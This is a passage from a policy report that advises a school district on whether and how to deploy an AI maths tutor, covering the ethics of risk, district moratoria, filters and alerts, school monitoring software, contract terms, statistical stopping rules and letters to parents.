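The likelihood words have no numbers, however. A failure that happens once in a million conversations is "unlikely" in any one conversation but "expected" in a district with 10 million conversations a year. The tutor would be rated High risk on the first reading and Unacceptable on the second. The Institute says it takes scale into account and gives more weight to features families can't switch off, but its researchers make the final judgement, so two careful teams could disagree on the rating.

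Read literally, the bottom row would also keep every AI tutor's rating at High or above, since no test can completely rule out a severe harm. In practice, the Institute applies the matrix to harms its testers have documented, so a product can still get a lower rating, but it is more likely to get one if the test is small. Khanmigo's overall rating was Low, according to Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media*, while Gemini K–12's was High. The gap fits the view that a narrower product is safer. Before relying on this comparison, the board should ask how many crisis conversations the testers tried with Khanmigo and which version they used.

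### Many small gains against one child's life

Some philosophers think that no number of small benefits can outweigh a death. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a worker trapped in a television station's transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing the worker at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon argues that we should still carry out the rescue, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the worker's. Likewise, a pupil who would lose one mark in maths has no complaint comparable to that of a child who dies.

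Alastair Norcross replied to this kind of argument in *Comparing Harms* (1997) by pointing out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people think it permissible to keep a higher one for convenience. If that is right, we already let many small benefits outweigh some deaths. Schools likewise accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they take children to a museum by bus.

The trapped worker is already suffering, while nobody knows which child a tutor will harm, if any. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that we should usually judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. If the maths tutor's risk is spread evenly, each pupil has a 1 in 3.7 million chance of injury a year, and most parents accept much larger risks for smaller benefits than a year of maths tutoring. Sophia Reibetanz had argued in 1998 that if we know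 somebody will be harmed, that person's complaint should count at full strength, even if we can't yet say who it is. Her argument matters more to a vendor than to one district, because a vendor that serves a hundred districts like this one should expect 1.35 injuries a year and can be fairly sure that some child will be hurt.

Taken strictly, Reibetanz's view would rule out school buses, since a fatal accident is almost certain in a large enough country. Frick's view seems the better guide for the board, but it supports using the tutor only if each child's own prospects are good, and the risk isn't spread evenly among children.

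### The children who bear the risk

Suppose again that the 500 most distressed pupils bear all of the risk. With the maths tutor, each of them faces a 1 in 37,000 chance of serious injury a year, which is an expected loss of about $380 if an injury is valued at $14.2 million. Each also gains about $700 of learning, if distressed pupils learn as much as the others. The general chatbot carries ten times the risk, so the expected loss rises to about $3,800 while the gain stays at $700. The total benefit to the district is still far larger than the total harm, but these pupils would lose more than they gain while the others benefit.

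For the pupils at greatest risk, even the maths tutor's expected harm outweighs its benefit if the chat adds only $70 worth of learning to what exercises would teach. A board would miss this if it looked only at district averages, so it should do the calculation separately for these pupils and treat a bad result as a reason to change the product or withhold the chat from them.

Children's inability to consent makes the objection stronger. An adult can stop using a chatbot, but the law requires children to attend school, and a teacher may set work on the tutor. Parents can consent for their children, but a busy parent may sign the form with little thought about the risk. Sven Ove Hansson proposed a test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that doesn't rely on consent: we may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.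 School buses pass this test because nearly every child who rides one needs to get to school. An AI tutor passes only if the pupils most at risk also benefit from it.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing the tutor also harms children, although nobody will be able to identify which ones. Some pupils will stay behind in maths when the tutor would have helped them catch up, and others may be in danger and have nobody to tell.

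A tutor that works well could prevent more injuries than it causes. If the maths tutor handles 95% of its 270 risky pupil-weeks properly, an adult hears about a child in danger roughly 256 times a year. If one in 19,000 of those alerts prevented an injury, the tutor would prevent as many injuries as it causes. That is a low requirement, and it is the best argument for a school tutor with reliable alerts. But some of these children might have told a friend or a teacher if the tutor hadn't been there, and no study has measured how many.

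Parents may still answer that one child's death is too many. "Zero tolerance" makes more sense as a rule about conduct than as a limit on the failure rate, because a limit of zero would rule out every tutor. The 988 line requires its staff to screen every contact even though it knows they will sometimes fail, and a district could similarly refuse to tolerate any *known* fault that it or the vendor has left unfixed. It could also refuse to let any learning benefit justify sexual content, and require the vendor to treat every instance as an emergency.

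### Who wants children to have access

America's two largest school districts have restricted pupils' use of generative AI. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium for pupils up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14), which affects nearly 600,000 children (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*). At most 50,000 high-school pupils can take part in pilots, under a trained teacher's direct supervision. Later that day, Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on district devices for a year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Both districts had blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in 2022, then softened their positions within months. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium (Walker,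 2026, *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*).

Teachers' unions differ over how far to restrict AI. The American Federation of Teachers, with 1.8 million members, wants to end pupils' use of AI in elementary schools and ban companion chatbots for under-16s. The elementary-school ban would cover digital tutors, Education Week (2026) reports. The union's president said she was "not calling for a total ban on AI", according to AFT's *‘Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On’*. The union also works with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to train teachers, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026).

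*Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (CalMatters, 2026), by the president of the California Federation of Teachers, calls for a moratorium until the state passes a law on training, privacy, teachers' control over the technology and protecting teachers from being replaced by it. The state could meet all of those conditions without changing how often an AI tutor fails a child in crisis. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) argues for keeping AI out of public education until people "fully understand" its risks. Taken literally, that condition is as hard to meet as a failure rate of zero.

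Doctors' organisations have concentrated on AI companions. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *AI Chatbots* (2026) calls companions unsafe for children and warns that anxious or depressed teenagers may be especially vulnerable. In Children and Screens' *Experts Vote 7–2 to Support Parental Permission for Minors*, a panel of specialists backs parental consent before anyone under 18 uses a companion. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* is milder about chatbots in general and tells doctors to help families agree on rules. This guidance doesn't settle whether a fractions tutor is safe enough, but it gives the board good reason to refuse one that acts like a friend.

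In its Gemini K–12 assessment, Common Sense Media recommends age bands for AI in general: no use up to age 5, direct supervision from 6 to 12, and independent use from 13 only with clear rules and regular check-ins. Common Sense Media (2026) also wants Google to turn off AI search by default for minors.

Vendors generally prefer safeguards to exclusion. OpenAI has a teen mode, and Google has a version of Gemini for children under 13. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, similarly opposes blanket bans and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Regulators mostly take a position between safeguards alone and exclusion. England's standards and the new laws in New York and California restrict what a chatbot may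 do without keeping children off it altogether.

### Changing who gets the tutor and what it does

The board has options between giving every pupil the same tutor and refusing it. One is a narrow licence, as in New York's pilots. Pupils there may use Edia, a maths tool, for 20 minutes a week, in class and never for homework, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. That adds up to 12 hours over 36 weeks, the same amount that researchers in Sierra Leone asked pupils to complete in eight weeks. Pupils have little opportunity to confide in the software during a short, supervised session, so the cap should reduce risk much more than it reduces learning. However, New York's approval process currently checks privacy and security, so approval there doesn't show that a tool can handle a disclosure.

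Age limits can remove more of the benefit than of the risk. Suppose the district follows New York and keeps the tutor only for its 15,000 high-school pupils, and that these pupils have 80% of the risky conversations. The maths tutor's expected failures would fall by 20%, from 13.5 to 10.8 a year, while the value of the learning would fall by 70%, from $35 million to $10.5 million. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher who wants tighter rules for high schools, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers were "extremely vulnerable".

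There are still good reasons to restrict younger children's use. They may believe whatever the software tells them, and New York's main concern was that AI would displace human contact and hands-on learning. In the Sierra Leone trial, the younger classes showed no detectable gains. But a board that is mainly worried about suicide shouldn't assume that an age limit has addressed that risk.

Any restriction also needs exceptions. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools, told Walker that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English. New York exempts assistive technology that a pupil's disability plan requires, and lets English learners keep other necessary tools.

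An opt-out can reduce the risk further if the most distressed children use it. Suppose families and counsellors move 250 of the 500 most distressed pupils to the exercises without the chat. If the chat adds $70 of learning per pupil, those 250 lose $17,500 of learning in total, while the maths tutor's expected harm falls by about $96,000 a year. With the general chatbot, expected harm would fall by nearly $1 million a year. The district won't know who all of these pupils are, and a child would soon notice being on a list, so the district should offer the version without the chat to any family that asks and not require a reason.

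## Launching with safeguards and rules for stopping

The board's estimate of 13.5 failures a year assumed that the maths tutor fails in 5% of risky pupil-weeks. If the board buys the tutor, the actual rate will depend largely on the filters, the limits on use and the adults who answer alerts. Some failures will get past all of these safeguards, so the board also has to decide before the launch what would make it switch the tutor off.

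### Narrowing the subject

Children have fewer occasions to confide in a tutor that sticks to maths, but telling a model to stick to teaching does little to make it safer when they do confide in it. In Park and colleagues' tests, calling the models educational assistants reduced failures on harmful content only from 31.5% to 28.4%. Adding safety instructions reduced them to 18.2%, and a detailed list of risks to 14.1%. The simulated users were trying to extract something harmful, so ordinary pupils should see far fewer failures. Still, the board should be wary of a vendor whose main safeguard is telling the model that it is a maths tutor.

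Removing an ability is safer than instructing the model not to use it. New South Wales's school chatbot produces only text, according to the NSW Department of Education, so it can't draw a sexualised picture for a book cover. A maths tutor has little need to draw people or search the web.

Pupils will wander off the subject anyway. The South Australia Department for Education found that 94% of students' interactions with its chatbot, EdChat, related to curriculum subjects, and the other 6% did not. EdChat covers every subject, so the off-topic rate may be lower for a maths tutor. But if only 1% of the district's 10 million annual conversations strayed, that would be 100,000 conversations, and the tutor needs a better response to them than steering the pupil back to maths.

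### Filtering messages

Filters can prevent more failures than instructions can, but some work much better than others. On the same harmful-content tests, a filter called Qwen3Guard reduced failures to 6.4%, while Llama Guard and a third filter, ShieldGemma, left them at about 20%. When Park and colleagues gave the filters their list of educational risks, ShieldGemma's failure rate fell to 3.3%, but Llama Guard's fell only to 17.6%. The board should therefore ask the vendor which filter it uses and how it has adapted that filter for children.

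The tutor needs to filter both the pupil's messages and its own replies, as Rori did. Filtering replies may stop a harmful answer, but only a check on the pupil's messages can detect a disclosure. Blocking such a message isn't enough, because a child who mentions suicide and then sees an error notice may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it.

### Limiting the length of conversations

No trial has isolated the effect of limiting conversation length. The support for a limit comes from tests in which models failed more often in longer conversations, and from Rori, whose designers used a limit alongside several other safeguards. Even a simple limit can fail. In Rori's classroom test, Levonian and Henkel found that a bug undercounted pupils' messages and let some conversations run one turn too long.

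A pupil can get round a limit on each conversation by starting another, so the district also needs a daily limit. The Department for Education wants a tutor to block further use at the limit until a member of staff resets it. That is sensible for a pupil who won't stop chatting, but it could cut off a child halfway through a disclosure. The tutor should check for signs of danger before it closes a session and, if it finds any, pass the child to an adult.

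*The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* proposes monitoring the direction of a conversation as well as its length. Software would judge whether the user is moving towards coping and seeking help, or towards isolation and fixation on harm. This might catch slow deterioration that a filter scoring single messages would miss, but the paper does not test the design.

### Handing a child to a named adult

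Levonian and Henkel thought that Rori's way of ending high-risk conversations was "not ideal" and suggested opening a live chat with a person or connecting the child to someone at school.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller procedure in a mental health app that schools buy. When the app detects possible danger, it asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil says yes, the app asks about the severity, gives a hotline number and helps the pupil write a safety plan, while school staff get an email and a text message. If the pupil says no, one of the company's clinicians reads the chat within 24 hours.

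Asking the pupil is an easy way to sort out false alarms, but a frightened child may say no, and 24 hours is a long time to wait if the child is in danger. The district could keep the question and have somebody read the denials the same evening. The study measured changes in pupils' distress, so it can't show how well the alerts work. Some of the researchers also work for the company.

Each alert should go to a particular person, with a deputy for when that person is ill or asleep. British organisations that use cameras and other technology to prevent suicides in public places have had trouble arranging this. In *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, a survey of professionals, one respondent asked "who responds when they send an alert?" and said this was harder to organise than the cameras.

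### Human supervision

The example district can't afford to have a person check every message, as Eedi did in its British trial. Spending even one minute on each of 10 million conversations a year would take about 167,000 hours, or 111 full-time staff working 1,500 hours each.

The practical alternative is a teacher in the room, as in Sierra Leone. The teacher won't read every screen but may notice that a pupil has stopped working or is crying. This protection ends with the lesson, which is a good reason to keep the tutor off at home for at least the first term, unless the district already has someone to read alerts at night.

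### Why five layers may protect little better than one

If the model and the filter each miss 10% of disclosures, together they miss only 1%, as a vendor may argue, provided that the two make their mistakes independently.

Suppose nine disclosures in ten are plain, and each layer misses 2% of those. The tenth is veiled, and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but the share that both miss is

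0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%,

nearly seven times the vendor's figure. A third layer of the same kind would reduce it only to about 5.5%, although simple multiplication would give 0.1%.

Park and colleagues' results show that a filter can reduce some kinds of failure and barely affect others. Without their list of risks, ShieldGemma cut failures involving bias and hate speech from 28.1% to 2.1%, but failures involving misinformation stayed at 46.4%, and those involving explanations too difficult for the pupil fell only from 72.5% to 72.4%. These are mostly teaching faults, but a filter could just as easily add no protection for the kinds of disclosure that the model itself tends to miss.

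An added safeguard helps most when it relies on different evidence from the others. Two filters that read the same sentence may both miss a child's slang, but a check for sudden rises in late-night use doesn't depend on wording. A button marked "I need to talk to someone" needs no interpretation. Some children would use it. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, describe a middle-school pupil near Seattle, possibly a victim of trafficking, who deliberately typed messages where monitoring software would pass them to staff.

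### What an alert is worth

Even an accurate alert can often be wrong when few children are in danger. Suppose the district gave all 50,000 pupils a general chatbot, and 75 of them were at risk in a given week. An alert that catches 95% of those pupils raises about 71 true alarms. If it flags 0.1% of the other 49,925, it also raises about 50 false ones.

| Product | Pupils at risk in a week | Others wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
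|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 75 | 0.1% | 71 | 50 | 59% |
| General chatbot | 75 | 1% | 71 | 499 | 12% |
| Maths tutor | 7.5 | 0.1% | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| Maths tutor | 7.5 | 1% | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |

Alerts from the safer product are therefore less trustworthy. At a 1% error rate, staff monitoring the maths tutor would read about 70 false alarms for every child in danger, and after a month they might well be slow to open the next one.

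The board should ask whether the vendor's false-alarm rate is the share of pupils wrongly flagged each week, as in the table, or the share of messages, which a vendor might quote instead. If a pupil sends 30 messages a week and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, about 3% of pupils will set off a false alarm each week, which means nearly 1,500 false alarms instead of 50.

Staff can reduce the work without changing the software's accuracy. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, a study of American health records, found that the work depends on the threshold, on how staff handle repeated alerts about the same patient, and on how many of the flagged patients clinicians already know about. A school could send a second alert about the same child straight to the counsellor already handling the case. But it shouldn't silence repeat alerts, because the child may be getting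 worse.

### What school monitoring software has shown

American schools have years of experience with such alerts, because many use separate software that scans what pupils write on school devices. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell it. According to the companies' websites, 12 monitor pupils around the clock and 10 use AI to flag messages, but only 6 have people who review the flags.

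One of the few public counts of false alarms comes from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis which found that software called Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts there in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework. It is respectable for a third of the alerts to be real, given how rare real problems are, but staff still looked into a child's writing about 800 times without finding one.

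The launch in Lawrence went badly. The Lawrence Journal-World reports nearly 190 alerts within a few weeks, many outside school hours, and the superintendent acknowledged that staff hadn't had enough training. By October 2025 the district had replaced Gaggle with another monitoring program without a board vote, according to the newspaper's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025).

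In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of enrolment. At the same rate, the example district would have 5,000 pupils flagged a year. Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, reported fewer than 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. The districts may have counted different things, but a gap that large suggests that settings and local practice matter at least as much as the product.

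False alarms can hurt children. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whom police arrested after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made to friends. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and kept her from them until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software as intended. In Polk County, the alerts led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation. Some of those pupils may have needed urgent care, but no one has published what happened to them afterwards.

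Monitoring records can themselves put pupils at risk. Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive documents with pupils' names, because the links needed no password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly from their phones at night. At least six of the Vancouver documents may have revealed to staff that a pupil was gay or transgender. Durham, North Carolina, dropped Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family.

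Monitoring may also stop children from asking for help. Bryan and Lurye quote an Oklahoma pupil who stopped searching for anything personal on a school laptop, even questions about menstruation. If the district's pupils react the same way, there will be fewer alerts and the tutor will look safer, although the children are no better off.

The case for software that flags at-risk pupils is real but rests mostly on individual stories. K-12 Dive reports that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, heard of pupils at imminent risk whom schools would not otherwise have found. But researchers who study the software wrote in TIME in 2024 that nobody had checked how many flagged pupils were at risk or counted the pupils it missed. The vendor GoGuardian claims that counties using its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools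 to prevent suicides*. This is weak evidence of the software's effect, because counties that buy it may differ from others in wealth or health care.

Vancouver pays Gaggle about $328,000 over three years, roughly the cost of one more counsellor. Before buying any alert system, a district should compare its price with the cost of hiring more counsellors. A RAND researcher told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few mental health staff.

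### A plan for the first year

Australia's two state chatbots reached pupils gradually. Digital Watch's *NSW expands secure AI platform NSWEduChat across schools* reports that New South Wales began with 16 schools in early 2024, followed by 50 schools the next term, all staff late that year, and pupils from Year 5 upwards a year later. South Australia Department for Education records show that even within a pilot school, year groups got access on different dates.

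The example district could move faster because it has already run a pilot. The last column is based on the estimate of 13.5 failures a year at full scale.

| Weeks | Pupils | Condition for moving on | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 2,500 | A test alert from every school in the district has reached the right adult, by day and by night | 0.1 |
| 7 to 18 | 10,000 | Staff have read alerts on time, and false alarms haven't overwhelmed them | 0.9 |
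| 19 to 36 | 50,000, less those who opt out | | 6.8 |

The staged release cuts the first year's expected failures from 13.5 to about 7.8, but only because fewer pupils use the tutor, which also delays the learning in the same proportion. It is worth doing because it will expose a wrong address or an unread inbox while few children depend on the tutor.

A trained reader should open each alert within 15 minutes, at any hour when pupils can use the tutor, and phone the safeguarding lead if a child may be in immediate danger. At the lower false alarm rate, the maths tutor would produce about 57 alerts a week. If each takes 15 minutes to review, that is about 14 hours of work, although someone must still be on duty the rest of the time. At the higher rate, the reviews would take about 127 hours a week, more than three full-time jobs. The district should decide how to staff this work before it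 accepts the vendor's threshold.

Alerts should go to police only as a last resort. TIME reports that many schools send weekend alerts straight to police because no staff are working. RAND advises schools to limit the role of police and to record what follows each alert, including false alarms, discipline and police involvement, according to District Administration.

Staff should also read conversations that set off no alert, but reading 300 at random each week would almost never find a missed disclosure. The district would have nearly 280,000 conversations a week, and the alert would miss a child in danger about once every two or three weeks. In Rori's records, by contrast, 40 of the 48 unflagged conversations that scored just below the thresholds contained something that called for caution or a correction.

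A sensible weekly sample might be 100 conversations that nearly set off an alert, 100 from pupils with unusual patterns of use, such as long or late sessions, and 100 chosen at random. The random ones are necessary because only they give a fair estimate of how common milder faults are.

After every update to the model, instructions or filters, the vendor should rerun the tests with simulated pupils before any real pupil uses the new version. The vendor needs about 430 different prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed disclosures from 5% to 10%. The new version should then go to the first group of schools for two weeks before the others get it.

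### Contract terms

The district can demand very little after a failure unless the contract already provides for it.

| Subject | What the contract should require |
|---|---|
| Logs | Transcripts, filter scores, the time of each alert and the model version, all behind a login, with a fixed date for deletion |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of a confirmed catastrophic failure in *any* district that uses the tutor |
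| Updates | 30 days' notice with test results, or less for an urgent safety fix |
| Suspension | The district may switch off the chat at once, in one school or all of them, and the vendor refunds the fee for that period |
| Investigation | The vendor preserves the records and helps to find the cause, but the district decides what counts as a failure |

The most valuable of these terms may be the one requiring the vendor to report incidents in other districts. If the vendor serves a hundred similar districts, about 99% of its failures will affect pupils in the other districts. If the vendor objects that those cases are confidential, it can describe what went wrong without naming the child or the school.

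The refund keeps money from influencing the decision to suspend. At $15 per pupil, the licences cost $750,000 a year, or about $21,000 per school week. A superintendent who had to forfeit that sum might be tempted to wait for more evidence before suspending.

### Two stopping rules

The first rule is that one confirmed catastrophic failure suspends the chat pending a review, though pupils can keep using the exercises. A failure should count as confirmed once the safeguarding lead and a clinician from outside the district have read the transcript and agreed that the failure belongs on the board's list of catastrophic failures. They shouldn't wait to find out whether the child was injured.

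The district will probably have to use this rule. If staff discover and confirm only a fifth of the 13.5 failures expected in a full year, they can expect to suspend the tutor two or three times, with about a 93% chance of at least one suspension. Each suspension gives the district time to check whether an update has suddenly made the tutor worse and to fix a known fault. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has exceeded the 50 a year the board accepted.

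The review should therefore be short, perhaps two or three school days. The vendor reruns the conversation and reworded versions of it many times, and the district checks whether other pupils received similar replies. If the vendor finds the cause, it fixes the fault and repeats the tests. If the failure looks like a rare accident with no particular cause, the board has to decide whether its estimate of how often such failures happen is still right. The board shouldn't restart the chat just because the bad reply hasn't happened again.

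The second rule is a count of *serious* faults, such as congratulating a pupil on using cannabis. Suppose the board can tolerate an average of 2 a term. If the faults occur independently, the number in a term follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k faults is

e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!

The chances of 0 to 5 faults add up to 98.3%, so 6 or more would occur by chance in about 1.7% of terms. The district can suspend the tutor as soon as the sixth fault occurs.

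| Suspend at | Chance of suspending if the average is still 2 | If it has doubled to 4 | If it has tripled to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 faults | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 5 faults | 5% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 faults | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |

A limit of 6 would seldom lead to the suspension of a sound tutor, but it would miss a doubling of the fault rate in about four terms out of five. A board that considers suspensions only a minor disruption might prefer 4 or 5. Whichever limit it picks, staff must read about the same number of transcripts each term, since reading twice as many would double the fault count even if the tutor hadn't changed.

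### Checking every week

A termly limit reacts slowly to a sudden change. Three serious faults in the first fortnight would be alarming, but they are only half the limit of six. Checking every Monday whether the count so far is surprisingly high could catch the change sooner, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With 36 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 84%. Checks of a running total overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

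Vaccine researchers have the same problem, because they want to find a dangerous side effect quickly without withdrawing a good vaccine over a coincidence. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published a widely used solution in 2011, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. Each week, researchers compare the number of cases so far, c, with the number they would expect by now if the vaccine were safe, μ. When c is greater than μ, they calculate

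c × ln(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ).

This score rises as the count climbs further above what they expected. They raise a signal when it passes a limit set high enough that the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined is only 5%. American health officials used weekly tests of this kind to detect an excess of fever-related seizures after a combined measles and chickenpox vaccine. A follow-up study estimated about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

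If the district expects 6 serious faults over a 36-week year, the limit for the score is about 3.34. The test then gives these limits for the running total.

| Week | Faults expected so far | Suspend if the total has reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 7 |
| 24 | 4 | 11 |
| 36 | 6 | 14 |

The weekly test requires 7 faults by week 12, while the termly rule requires 6. The weekly test's limit is higher because it also allows the district to stop in week 2. Over a whole year, each method has at most about a 5% chance of suspending a tutor whose fault rate hasn't changed. The district should choose one method in advance, because using both would raise that chance. During the staged release, it should also lower the expected numbers to match the smaller group of pupils and recalculate the limits.

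Vaccine researchers know the usual rate of seizures from earlier medical records, whereas the board simply chose its figure of 2 faults a term. A signal therefore means that the tutor is worse than the board agreed to accept, which is enough to justify suspending it. One district also has too few faults to notice a modest change. A vendor that pooled a hundred districts would expect 200 faults a term and could not miss a rise to 300, which is another reason to share incidents.

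### How people report incidents today

American schools have no national system for reporting AI tutor failures comparable to the one doctors used to report the first 15 bowel obstructions after the RotaShield vaccine. A teacher who finds a dangerous reply can complain to the vendor, and a teacher who learns that a child is in danger may have to tell child protection services. But that second report is about the child, so the AI tutor's earlier failure to notice the danger may go unrecorded.

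The main public collections rely on volunteers and the press. The AI Incident Database's *Lawrence Public Schools (USD 497)* page, for example, lists one incident, based on a single report, in which students alleged that Gaggle wrongly flagged their schoolwork. Anyone can submit an incident, so the database is useful for learning what can go wrong, but failures that never reach the news seldom appear there.

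A few governments are starting to require official reporting. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone may have died as a result. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count doesn't include cases where they should have made a referral but didn't.

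Until something better exists, neighbouring districts that use the same tutor could agree to exchange a short form giving the date, the model version, the type of failure, how staff found it and whether an alert arrived. They should leave out the transcript and anything else that could identify the child.

### What to tell parents

The NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* is a fair model for the letter to parents before a launch. It tells them that the department records every question and answer and that teachers may read these with the child's name attached. In rare cases, the department may have to report a self-harm concern to child protection authorities. The notice also says that children don't have to use the chatbot.

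It leaves out what a worried parent most needs to know. It warns that the chatbot can give incorrect answers, but it doesn't mention that the filter can miss a child in danger, or how soon anyone reads an alert. The example district could add a paragraph such as this:

> The tutor looks for signs that a child is in danger and alerts a member of staff. It will sometimes miss these signs, or raise an alert about a child who is fine. Please do not rely on it to notice that your child is unhappy. If you prefer, your child can use the exercises without the chat.

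The district should also tell parents who can see the records and how it will use and store them, as the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends for monitoring software. Pupils need the same information in simpler words. In Durham, a teacher who didn't know the school was testing the monitoring software Gaggle promised a class that an assignment on mental health would be confidential. An alert then exposed what one pupil had written.

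After a failure, staff should first make sure the child is safe. The safeguarding lead should then call the family the same day, unless a parent may be the source of the danger. The lead should tell them what the tutor wrote or missed, what the school has done and who will stay in touch. The family should be able to read the transcript with a counsellor present. In other cases, such as an alert about a pupil's sexuality, the lead may need to tell parents about a danger without repeating everything the child wrote.

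The district should write to the other families within a day or two. It should explain in general terms what kind of failure occurred, whether the chat is off and when families will hear more. The letter shouldn't identify the child, describe any method of self-harm or guess at the cause. Parents whose children used the tutor that week may need to check on them now, so the letter shouldn't wait for the review to end, even if the district's lawyers want to say nothing until then.
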